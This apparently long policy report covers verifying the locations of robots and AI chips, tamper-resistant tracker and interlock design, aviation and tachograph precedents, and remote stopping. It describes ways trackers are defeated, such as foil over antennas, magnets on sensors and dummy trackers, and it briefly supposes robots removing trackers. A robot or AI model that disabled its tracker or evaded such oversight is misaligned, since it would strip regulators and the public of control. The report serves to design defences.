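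One defence against forged signals is to check that the navigation data really came from the satellites, which Galileo has let receivers do since 24 July 2025. Each satellite transmits a code computed from its data with a secret key, and the system releases the key only once it is too late for a forger to use it. The receiver then uses the key to recompute the code and compares the result with the code it received. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with this feature distinguished genuine Galileo messages from altered ones in outdoor trials in Norway. The service is free, and many existing receivers need only a software update to use it.

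The European Union already requires it in smart tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours. They closely parallel the proposed tracker, because a haulage company may gain from a false record of where its truck has been. However, a tachograph keeps records for inspectors and does not provide a live feed.

A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and authenticating the data in those signals doesn't authenticate the arrival times. Galileo's operators are adding another service that uses an encrypted signal to authenticate the distance measurement itself. EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says that testing began on 3 December 2025 and that nearly all the satellites are due to have the final configuration within 2026. Until trackers use this service, a permit rule that required only "authenticated satellite positioning"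 would leave the timing unprotected.

Cross-checks between sensors can help reveal a false position. If a robot that can't exceed 1.5 m/s seems to have moved 3 km in ten seconds, the position is wrong, because the robot can have covered at most 15 metres. A motion sensor inside the tracker can show whether the machine was moving at all, and the identity of the nearest phone mast gives a rough location that doesn't depend on satellites. The robot's cameras could provide a better check than either, but they feed the main computer, which the tracker is supposed to work without.

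Signatures and sensor comparisons can't help if the reporting radio fails or somebody jams it, so the regulator's system has to raise an alarm when reports stop arriving. It can't raise one for every missed message, because a fleet of 100,000 machines reporting once a minute should send 144 million reports a day, and if 1% go astray, there would be 1.44 million false alarms. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to about 144 a day if the losses were independent.

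Lost messages wouldn't be independent events, because a robot in an underground car park loses every message until it comes out. The system would need a map of known dead spots and a limit on how long a machine may stay in one. If lost messages also triggered a stop, a single jammer could halt every robot on the street. For slow machines, an alarm followed by a call to the operator seems a better first response.

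### Finding a machine from its own transmissions

Outside receivers can also locate a transmitter without relying on its message. In direction finding, a receiver with several antennas measures the direction a signal is coming from. Two such receivers in different places give two lines on a map, and the transmitter is where they cross. An error of 2 degrees shifts a line sideways by 35 metres at a distance of 1 km, and by 350 metres at 10 km. Buildings can cause larger errors, because the strongest signal may be a reflection.

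Other systems compare arrival times. If receivers A and B have synchronised clocks and pick up the same transmission at times t_A and t_B, their distances from the machine differ by

d_B − d_A = c(t_B − t_A).

Comparing arrival times at two receivers cancels out the unknown time of transmission, so nobody has to trust the machine's clock. Suppose the 3 km road now has a receiver at each end, and A picks up the robot's signal 4 microseconds before B. The robot is then 1.2 km nearer to A than to B. Since the two distances add up to 3 km, it must be 0.9 km from A and 2.1 km from B. If the robot might have left the road, it could be anywhere on a hyperbola, and a third receiver is needed to determine where.

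The receivers' clocks have to agree very closely, because a disagreement of 100 nanoseconds would put the robot's calculated position 15 metres from its true place on the road. A city with such receivers could check every position a robot broadcasts against the place the broadcast came from. The method fails if the robot stops transmitting or if fewer than three receivers can pick it up.

### Distance bounding

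A verifier can get a stronger guarantee by asking the machine a question and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the machine's distance d satisfies

d ≤ ct/2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. A round trip of 1 millisecond places the device within 150 km, and one of 10 microseconds places it within 1.5 km.

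The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned this into a protocol in the early 1990s. *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (2020) describes its three phases. The device first commits itself to secret values. The verifier then sends random one-bit challenges, one at a time, and times each answer. Finally, the device proves its identity, and the verifier accepts only if the proof is valid and every answer came quickly enough. A device that answered before the challenge arrived, to seem nearer, would have to guess. With 20 rounds and an even chance in each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

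The longer a device takes to answer, the looser the limit on its distance. Suppose receiver A now sends challenges to the robot on the road, 0.9 km away. The signal takes 6 microseconds for the round trip. If the robot takes another 4 microseconds to compute its answer, A measures 10 microseconds, which shows only that the robot is within 1.5 km. If computing takes a millisecond, the limit grows to more than 150 km, which is useless for finding a robot in a city.

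*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the distance estimate d = c(t_m − t_d)/2, in which the verifier subtracts a known processing time t_d from the measured time t_m. A device that computes faster than the verifier assumed will seem nearer than it is. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) gives the possible error as 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so a dishonest device could appear up to 150 metres too near if the verifier allows a microsecond for processing, or up to 150 km if it allows a millisecond.

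The verifier sets a cut-off for the reply time. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives this as twice the permitted distance divided by the speed of light, plus the longest permitted processing time. A verifier that accepts devices up to 1.5 km away and allows them 5 microseconds to answer would need a cut-off of 15 microseconds, but a device that could answer instantly would then pass from 2.25 km away. Designers therefore use one-bit messages and very light calculations, and a regulator would want dedicated radio hardware instead of an app on the robot's computer.

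The guarantee also covers only a machine's maximum distance. A machine can seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer, because its signal can't travel faster than light. A quick answer therefore proves that a robot is inside a permitted district, and so not in a forbidden one across town, while a slow answer proves nothing about where it is.

### The same check over the internet

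Timing a machine's reply over the internet is much cheaper than building radio receivers, since the cables and servers already exist. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of fibre between the machine and the server timing it. Detours, queues and radio links add delay, which quickly makes the limit on the machine's distance less precise.

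| Connection | Round trip | The device is within |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 10 microseconds | 1.5 km |
| Fibre to a nearby server | 0.79 milliseconds | 79 km |
| Direct radio | 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| Mobile network | 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km |
| Fibre across continents | 100 milliseconds | 10,000 km |

The mobile row uses the full speed of light because part of the route is by radio, where signals can exceed the fibre limit. Its 30 milliseconds is a typical delay, and for a robot in Tallinn it would give a circle reaching past Lisbon.

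In *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale. They ran 42 servers in 29 countries for 20 days in August 2026 and timed replies from computers that were scanning the internet. When three or four servers timed the same computer, they typically narrowed its location to a region with a radius of 7,442 km. With at least 20 servers, the typical radius fell to 427 km. The method was better at ruling out false locations than at finding true ones. Of the 113,655 addresses whose replies were quick enough to test, commercial databases had placed 6,852 (6%) too far away for the replies to have arrived so quickly, even at the speed of light.

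How precisely a machine can be located depends mostly on its distance from the nearest reference server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements on rented AI chips in data centres. In one run, the nearest usable server gave a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out Sydney and New York for a machine said to be in Sofia, but not Reykjavik. The best bound was 298 km for another chip and 79 km for a third, which was close to a reference point. In that last test, one of the 169 reference points gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, and it had to be discarded. Anyone who relies on reference servers therefore has to check their locations too.

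### Tracking AI chips

Most of the recent work on checking locations over the internet concerns AI chips, because the United States restricts their export to China and smugglers get round the rules. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip is like a stolen robot in that the person holding it controls its power supply and network connection.

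Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, and his colleagues judged possible methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, in which trusted servers time a chip's replies, passed. Satellite positioning was among the methods that failed. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. That result comes from a cost model, and nobody has yet tested both methods side by side on smuggled chips.

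CSET's full report, *Tracking AI Chips*, concludes that checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their significant shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is modest for the industry.

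In December 2025 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, described monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and stated that its chips contained no hardware tracking or kill switches. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate location partly from the time it took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even where it is required, the customer installs the software, so it is not an independent tracker.

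Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill under consideration for the annual defence act that would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the House committee's version as letting the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and pings, so it may not lead to electronic tracking at all. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because only random ones would give smugglers no time to move the evidence.

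The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment. Given the working measurements and NVIDIA's own tool, rough checks on chips in data centres are clearly feasible, but this doesn't establish how well they would hold up against a determined smuggler.

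*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that Congress should watch who buys chips and how they use them, since chips are modular and easy to move. That may well be right for chips, because the government mainly wants to know who ends up with the computing power. The argument is weaker for robots, because vetting customers carefully wouldn't have told San Francisco's dispatchers which junctions the Waymo cars were blocking.

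### From chips to machines that move

A regulator needs only an occasional check that a data-centre chip is still at its approved address, and locating it to within 79 km may be precise enough if the nearest forbidden country is further away. A robot moves all day, however, and a 79 km radius is useless to police looking for one that has left a crash. Around Tallinn, a circle of that radius reaches most of the way across the sea to Helsinki.

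Satellite positioning is more useful for mobile robots than for data centres, where the building blocks the sky and the owner controls the wiring. A delivery robot spends most of its working time outdoors and can carry a sealed receiver. For machines like that, satellites are the only cheap source of positions accurate to a few metres. Ping-based checks can catch a grossly false location, such as a stolen car reporting from its home garage when it is on another continent, if a reference server is near enough to reveal the discrepancy.

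Checking a machine's location within a city requires radio equipment nearby. If each post could time replies from up to 1.5 km away, about 30 posts would in theory cover Tallinn's 159 square kilometres, though buildings would increase that number. Phone masts already do something similar. A 4G mast tells each phone how early to transmit so that its signal arrives on time, in steps equivalent to 78 metres of distance. The designers wanted to stop signals from overlapping, not to detect faked locations, so a regulator couldn't treat those timings as proof without further safeguards. It would be cheaper to start with charging stations and depots, where robots return anyway, and to give police cars a portable verifier.

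Avellar and Grunewald point out that ping-based checks work only once a chip is running and connected, so they miss any diversion during shipping. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have secretly put separate location trackers into some shipments to address this. A stolen robot can also be switched off while it is being moved, so its tracker should have its own power and keep reporting when the machine is off.

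Some location checks don't require continuous tracking. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a device could prove that it is in an allowed area without revealing its exact location. That would suit a permit that confines a robot to a campus, but it wouldn't help anyone find the robot. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that officials pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy or trade office. Inspectors could do the same with robots at much shorter notice, since many robots can drive themselves to the inspection site.

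None of these methods can follow a machine that has stopped transmitting. After ten minutes of silence, a walking robot may be 900 metres from its last confirmed position and a car 18 km. The police then have to search in person, starting from that position.

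## How hard can tracking hardware be made to disable?

A sheet of kitchen foil over its antenna can silence a tracker in seconds, and a hammer can silence it for good. No manufacturer could comply with a law that demanded a tracker that "cannot be disabled". A workable rule would state who is trying to disable the device, what tools they have, how long they need and how soon somebody would notice. Inspectors could test claims like these:

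| Who is trying | What they can reach | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own software | The data connection to the tracker | No message over that connection can change or stop the tracker |
| The machine's own arms | The outside of the tracker and nearby cables | Unplugging or removing the tracker starts a safe stop within a second |
| An owner with hand tools | The whole machine, for as long as they like | Opening the tracker takes at least an hour, leaves visible damage and raises an alarm within five minutes |
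| A well-equipped laboratory | The machine and several spare trackers | Copying one tracker's key takes over a month and doesn't help with any other tracker |

The times are only examples. Only the software can realistically be made unable to disable the tracker, because a designer can leave out any circuit that would carry a command from the software to the tracker.

A humanoid robot that can use a screwdriver can reach any tracker its owner can reach. Mounting the tracker between the robot's shoulder blades might stop it from removing its own, but not from removing another robot's. Few robots today could plan to remove a tracker, but if one found a method, that method would work for every robot with the same software.

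### Scoring the effort

Security evaluators already score how much effort it takes to attack a device. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out a points system for sealed devices and has an annex on tachographs. Evaluators give points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, sample devices and tools that an attack needs, and for how long the attacker needs access to the device while at risk of being discovered. They score the attack once for working it out and once for repeating it on another device from written instructions, then add the two scores.

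Here are ENISA's points for two invented attacks: an owner breaking into a poorly protected tracker with hand tools, and a laboratory extracting the key from a well-protected one.

| | Owner works it out | Owner repeats it | Laboratory works it out | Laboratory repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 1 | Under an hour: 0 | Over a month: 5 | Up to a week: 3 |
| Skill | None: 0 | None: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 5 | One expert: 3 |
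| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Internal: 3 | Instructions only: 0 |
| Working trackers | One: 4 | One: 4 | Four: 8 | One: 4 |
| Tools | Ordinary: 1 | Ordinary: 2 | Custom-built: 5 | Specialised: 4 |
| Limits on access | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 26 | 14 |

The owner's attack scores 12 and the laboratory's scores 40. A device needs at least 14 for the lowest rating and at least 35 for the highest. Attackers will choose the easiest route, so the lowest-scoring attack should decide a device's rating, and this tracker gets none. If the owner needed a milling machine, which ENISA counts as specialised equipment, the score would rise from 12 to 16 and the tracker would reach the second-lowest rating.

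The points for access explain why a quick alarm protects a tracker. ENISA treats an attack as impossible if it takes longer than the attacker has, such as a two-week attack on a key that changes every week. If an inspector arrives within a day of the alarm, an attacker can't spend a week working on the tracker in its machine, but can practise beforehand on trackers from scrapped machines.

ENISA's method counts an attack as complete only when the attacker gains access to something the device protects, and its examples concern secret data and circuit designs. Wrapping the antenna in foil can block the signal without giving access to either. A tracker could therefore earn the top rating and still be blocked from transmitting in seconds, so a permit would need a separate test for this kind of attack.

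### A reference design

A tracker that met the four claims might be a sealed, phone-sized unit bolted to the machine's frame and wired to the electronics that power the motors.

A tracking unit with its own processor and battery keeps reporting when the machine's main computer or main power supply fails. If the unit draws 0.2 watts on average, a 15 watt-hour battery, about the capacity of a phone's, lasts 75 hours. Reporting less often while the machine is parked would extend that. Bugs in the tracker's own software can still make it fail, and a bad update could stop a whole fleet of trackers from reporting at once. Checking that satellite data is genuine also has drawbacks. In a 2025 consultation by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, users of Galileo's authentication service raised concerns about energy use in small battery-powered devices and a longer wait for the first authenticated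 position.

The tracker's signing key sits in a chip that computes signatures without releasing the key, so nobody can copy the tracker by reading its ordinary memory. But the tracker still produces valid signatures if the owner unbolts it and leaves it at home, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the machine is where the tracker is.

The data connection runs one way, from the tracker to the main computer. In a simple version, a small lamp in the tracker faces a light sensor wired to the computer, and nothing carries a signal back. The tracker can warn the computer that a stop is coming, so the computer can look for somewhere to park, but the computer can't send the tracker an order. It also can't send useful messages, such as a report from the cameras that the machine has entered a tunnel. Updates to the tracker have to come through its own radio or a workshop port, and an attacker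 may try either.

A sealed housing slows down people with tools. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which a circuit with a backup battery continuously monitors an envelope or cover around the electronics. If someone breaks through, the circuit can erase the tracker's key. They add that the drawbacks of this approach often limit its adoption. A flat battery is an obvious problem, because the tracker must then either lose its key, which strands an honest owner, or keep the key unprotected.

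Another approach sends radio waves around the inside of the housing and detects the change in their pattern when somebody inserts a tool. The researchers who proposed it in 2022 assumed that attackers couldn't predict how their tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might be able to, by rehearsing on a replica or a simulation of the device. The paper adds a surface whose reflections the device can alter. Such precautions make sense against an attacker with a laboratory, but they would be excessive on a sidewalk robot if the key in its tracker didn't work on any other device.

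The antennas need a clear view of the sky and of phone masts, so they can't go inside a metal body. Placing two of them on different sides keeps the tracker working when the machine falls over or one antenna breaks. The antennas are still the most exposed part, and a person can cover both without opening anything.

The design uses two heartbeats. The tracker sends one by wire to the interlock several times a second, and exchanges the other with the regulator's server about once a minute. If the wired heartbeat stops, the interlock detects that the tracker has failed or been removed. If the server heartbeat stops, staff know that something is wrong, but not whether the tracker has been wrapped in foil, has developed a fault or is in a basement without signal.

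The interlock should sit inside the motor electronics, since anyone could bridge a switch in an ordinary cable with a piece of wire. The interlock lets the motors run only while it receives a fresh coded signal from its own tracker. An owner who removes the tracker is left with a machine that won't move, which deters tampering better than any seal. This doesn't stop a thief who also replaces the motor electronics, or who loads the robot into a van.

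### Tunnels, basements and dead networks

An interlock that checks only whether its tracker is present and working needs no network. It would let a robot run in a basement with no signal, but not with the tracker removed. However, a thief could cover a car's antennas with foil and drive it away, because the tracker itself would still be working.

To defeat the foil, the interlock must also stop the machine when the tracker has had no contact with the server for some time. But the tracker can't distinguish between foil, a tunnel and a failed phone network. The server may be able to, because a network failure also cuts off neighbouring machines, but it can't pass this on to a machine it can't reach, so the same rule has to cover all three cases.

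A grace period lets the machine carry on for a fixed time after its last contact. How far it can get in that time depends on its speed:

| Grace period | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 180 m | 3.6 km |
| 20 minutes | 1.8 km | 36 km |
| 2 hours | 10.8 km | 216 km |

Norway's Lærdal Tunnel is 24.5 km long and takes about 18 minutes to drive through at 80 km/h. If the phone signal failed inside, a car with a 2-minute grace period would stop in the tunnel, one of the worst places to stop. A 20-minute grace period would let the car get out, but would also let a thief drive 36 km before the car stopped. The tracker could instead use a short grace period and extend it when the car's last confirmed position was at the entrance to a known tunnel.

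A local movement limit restricts how far or how fast the machine may go while it is out of contact. A delivery robot might be allowed to travel 300 metres at walking pace, which is enough to leave an underground car park but keeps the search area small. A robot that waits in a lift for half an hour uses none of this allowance, whereas a grace period would run out.

The tracker has to measure the distance on its own, without satellites or the main computer, and a cheap motion sensor isn't accurate enough. If the sensor's acceleration reading is off by a constant a, the position error after time t is ½at². With a at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A sealed sensor that counts wheel turns is much better. Humanoids have no wheels, so for them a speed cap combined with a grace period would be easier to enforce.

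Movement limits suit slow robots, which can stop almost anywhere. Cars need grace periods instead, because halting after 300 metres could leave them on a motorway. In both cases, only a signed reply from the server should reset the allowance, because otherwise a thief could reset it with a fake phone mast.

Long network failures are harder to deal with. If all of a city's masts fail at 6:00 and every robotaxi has a 20-minute grace period, the whole fleet will stop at 6:20. This would resemble the stalling of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, except that the law would require it. Varying the grace period between cars would spread out the stops, and a lower speed limit towards the end of the period would give each car time to find a parking place. The regulator could also send a signed extension over broadcast radio, which doesn't depend on phone masts. Each tracker would need another receiver,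 but for robotaxis this would probably be worth the money.

If a machine works in a basement every day, the building's owner could install a small relay that passes the tracker's messages to the internet. That would be better than loosening the rule for every machine in the city.

### Aircraft distress tracking

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Its transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, had stopped working about 40 minutes after take-off. Ten years later nobody had found the main wreckage. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, responded with a standard for tracking aircraft in distress. According to ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, new aeroplanes of more than 27,000 kg must automatically send information that gives their position at least once a minute when in distress.

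Routine tracking is much less frequent. *Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS), Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (Welton, 2024) gives the interval as 15 minutes for large passenger aircraft over oceans where air traffic control doesn't get more frequent positions. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 225 km in that time, so searchers would have to search a circle of 159,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece. With a report every minute, the circle shrinks to about 700 square kilometres. Airbus' *GADSS in Depth* (2018) notes that the crew can also isolate the routine system.

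The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets stricter certification requirements for the distress system. Under *CS ACNS.E.LAD.210 Normal operation* (2021) and the rules that follow it, the crew can't switch the system off in flight once it has activated itself. It stops when it detects a confirmed return to safe flight. The crew can cancel an activation they started themselves if the transmitter is still attached to the aircraft. The system must also keep working without normal electrical power for as long as the aircraft could stay in the air.

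Another provision is worth copying for robots. For some designs, EASA wants the system to activate if something unlikely in normal flight, such as the loss of several independent data sources at once, disables its trigger. Cutting off those sources would then set off the alarm. Transmission should start within five seconds, according to EASA's *CS ACNS.E.LAD.110 Transmission of the activation signals* (2021).

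EASA's requirements don't extend to protection against a pilot who wants to disappear, because *CS ACNS.E.LAD.001 Applicability and scope* (2021) explicitly excludes unlawful interference. In Britain, the CAA asks airlines in *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.210 Location of an aircraft in distress* to have procedures for disabling functions of the system to limit false alerts, and expects crews to tell air traffic control when they disable it. So the ban on switching the system off applies to the crew's normal controls after an automatic alert, and people can still disable it in other ways.

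The technical rules leave gaps too. One type of beacon may take its position from the aircraft's navigation equipment and switch to its own receiver if that source is lost. This backup would not help if the source kept working but gave the wrong position. EASA also doesn't require the system's self-monitoring to detect a failed transmission. The one-way kill switch at Goodwood had a similar weakness. For a robot, exchanging heartbeat messages with a server would close this gap.

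Later work deals with crews who can't or won't raise the alarm. EUSPA's *Standard published for remote activation of aircraft distress tracking beacons* describes an industry standard for activating a beacon from the ground through Galileo's satellites. EASA's 2021 requirements don't cover remote activation.

Getting the equipment into aircraft took far longer than writing the standard. ICAO's rule became applicable in November 2016 and covered aircraft built from January 2021. Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* reported that ICAO then moved the 2021 date to 2023 because the industry wasn't ready. After the pandemic, ICAO changed the rule again to cover aircraft delivered from January 2024, with another year to complete certification. ICAO's *Status of Contracting States’ Implementation of Standards* (2024), a bulletin from the last week before the deadline, acknowledged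 that some manufacturers would still miss it and that countries were granting exemptions.

*ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking*, by the airlines' trade association IATA, estimated that the number of non-compliant aircraft would peak at around 750 during 2025. The EU's exemptions were due to end by 30 June 2026, but Transport Malta's *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* (2026) told airlines that some aircraft types could have until 31 December as an exception. The United States told ICAO that it would instead rely on radar and on the positions that aircraft broadcast every few seconds. These broadcasts are more frequent than the standard requires, but a crew can switch them off.

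The rule took effect almost 11 years after the loss of MH370 and didn't cover the thousands of older airliners already flying. The equipment was late because certifying it was slow. A regulator that set a tracking deadline for robots before any certified tracker was on sale could expect the same series of exemptions.

Aviation rules also require air cargo trackers to turn off their phone radios in flight. EASA explains that each tracker needs at least two independent ways of doing this, and that the radio must turn off if either detects that the aircraft is flying. Two identical motion sensors don't count as independent. A robot shipped by air would need the same feature, which a thief could try to trigger on the ground. The interlock should therefore keep the motors off whenever the tracker is in flight mode.

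### The lorry tachograph

A pilot usually wants rescuers to find the aircraft, but a lorry driver may have good reason to falsify a tachograph, because hiding two hours at the wheel lets the driver deliver sooner or skip a break. A sealed sensor at the gearbox measures the lorry's movement and sends the data to a unit in the cab, where drivers insert personal cards.

Some drivers discovered that a magnet on the tachograph's gearbox sensor made the device record rest while the lorry was moving. In 2009 the EU responded by requiring newer tachographs to withstand or detect magnetic fields and to compare the gearbox signal with another source of motion data. Current models also compare the signal with satellite data and record any conflict. Inspectors' figures can't be used to estimate how common the fraud is, because they include only the drivers who get caught. But the EU has had to keep adding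 countermeasures to a device that was sealed from the start, which suggests that owners of robots would find weak points too.

Officers can now detect tachograph tampering faster. Under EU Regulation 165/2014, they can read warning data from a passing lorry by short-range radio, including attempted security breaches, power cuts and sensor faults. They can use the data to choose which lorries to stop, but not to issue automatic fines. On a road without such checks, tampering may still go unnoticed for weeks. The tachograph also records few positions. The regulation requires one at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving, in which a lorry at 80 km/h covers 240 km.

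The newest step is to authenticate the satellite data with Galileo's OSNMA service. All newly registered lorries and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with this function since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*. EUSPA expects almost all heavy goods vehicles in Europe to have it by 2028. Authentication makes false signals much harder to create but doesn't remove every risk, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025). EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* therefore goes too far in calling the resulting data "tamper-proof". Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming.

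The EU made hauliers replace tachographs in lorries already on the road, which ICAO did not attempt with aircraft. *Smart Tacho 2*, a guide by the supplier Rosenberger Telematics, lists the deadlines for cross-border traffic. New vehicles needed the second version of the smart tachograph from August 2023. Lorries with analogue or older digital devices had until the end of 2024 to switch, and those with the first smart version had until August 2025. Workshops had installed that first version as recently as August 2023, so some owners had to replace a device after only two years. Vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes followed in July 2026.

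A tachograph has no interlock, so a lorry can still drive when its tachograph is broken. Regulation 165/2014 requires a repair as soon as circumstances permit, and en route if the lorry can't return to base within a week. This is effectively a grace period, but it is far too long for a robot that might be out of control. Losing the satellite signal doesn't stop the lorry either. The trade news site trans.info argues that drivers and hauliers aren't responsible for temporary signal loss caused by jamming, which it attributes mainly to Russia and Belarus. It advises them to save the tachograph data and the error code to avoid unjust fines. An owner whose robot stopped because its signal was jammed would need similar protection, and the tracker's log could provide the evidence.

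### Who may replace a tracker?

Trackers break and their batteries wear out, so somebody has to be able to replace them. That person could also defeat the scheme by pairing the interlock with a dummy tracker. Restricting the work to manufacturers would limit how many people could do this, but it would give manufacturers a monopoly on repairs and leave owners unable to replace a tracker if the manufacturer went bankrupt. Letting owners do the work themselves would make the interlock almost worthless, because any owner could pair it with a dummy.

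Only approved workshops, fitters and manufacturers may install and repair tachographs. They apply the seals and identify themselves with cards that expire within a year, and every tachograph must be inspected at least every two years. National authorities also have to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and hauliers, because a workshop that depends on one big customer may overlook a broken seal.

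China has a repair rule for humanoids to go with their unalterable codes. Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports for the state news agency Xinhua that a repairer who replaces a key part must get authorisation, bind the code again and retest the robot. This rule concerns identification and doesn't require a tracker, but the same steps would work for one:

1. The workshop signs in to the register with its own key and gives the reason for the replacement.
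2. The register checks that nobody has reported the machine stolen, and cancels the old tracker's key.
3. The workshop installs the new tracker. The interlock accepts it only with a signed approval from the register, and the two devices then agree on a secret code that no other pair shares.
4. The register links the new tracker's public key to the machine's existing identification code.
5. The workshop moves the machine a short distance, compares its true position with the reported one, and sends a test stop command.

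Neither the workshop nor the register can complete a tracker replacement alone. A corrupt workshop could still pass off tampering as a repair, so the register should flag any workshop that replaces far more trackers than its competitors. Replacing the motor electronics also requires a new pairing, because they contain the interlock. Replacing the cameras or main computer wouldn't affect the pairing, so anyone could still do most repairs.

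A machine with a dead tracker can't drive itself to the workshop. Somebody could carry a delivery robot there, but a car or a tractor would need either a tow truck or a one-time signed permission to drive a set distance at low speed. Remote areas would need the signed permission, because a farmer could otherwise lose a week of harvest to a faulty battery.

Resale should be simpler, because the tracker and the code stay the same and only the name in the register changes. The seller must lose access to the machine's location, and any power to stop it, at the same moment. Otherwise, they could track the buyer. China's standard requires the owner to erase the stored data and release all bindings before a machine is recycled. The recycler should also destroy the tracker chip that holds the key, because attackers could otherwise buy intact trackers cheaply from scrapyards and practise on them.

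## How can a moving machine be stopped from a distance without doing harm?

A server can use the interlock to stop a machine remotely. It sends the tracker an order to withhold the coded signal that the motors need, and the motors lose power within a fraction of a second. A delivery robot on a wide pavement would simply stop, but most other machines could do harm if they lost power this way.

A drone with four rotors can't glide. If its motors stop at a height of 100 metres, it hits the ground about 4.5 seconds later at 160 km/h, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 15 m/s, it lands almost 70 metres further on.

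Cutting a car's drive power doesn't apply its brakes, so the car keeps rolling. Air and rolling resistance might slow it by only 0.15 m/s² on a level road, so from 15 m/s (54 km/h) it would roll for 750 metres. Brakes that spring on when the power fails, as many lorries have, would stop the car much sooner, but they would stop it wherever it happened to be, and in a tunnel it would trap the traffic behind it.

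Humanoid robots use their motors to stay upright, so cutting their power can make them fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* contrasts them with factory arms, which are usually safe without power. A 68 kg humanoid may fall on somebody, and the fall can be worse than whatever prompted the stop.

### Stop categories and the minimal risk condition

Factory engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine and cutting its power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

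- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. For a drone, a category 0 stop causes a crash, a category 1 stop is a landing, and a category 2 stop is a hover that lasts until the battery runs down. A humanoid that stands still and balances has made a category 2 stop. To make a category 1 stop, it has to kneel or sit before its power is cut.

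The categories don't cover where the machine stops, which matters far more on a road than in a factory. For driverless vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 4 vehicle, which drives itself under set conditions without needing a person ready to take over, must be able to reach this state by itself. The definition covers both stopping in the lane and driving back to a depot.

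China's first compulsory safety standard for automated driving sets out what triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre and how the vehicle carries it out, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a person must take over when asked.

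Humanoids have nothing comparable yet. A committee draft from ISO, the international standards body, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid serving in a restaurant. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show that the industry lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot. A study group of the engineering society IEEE spent 18 months on the gaps and called for new tests of stability and of how robots fall, according to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*.

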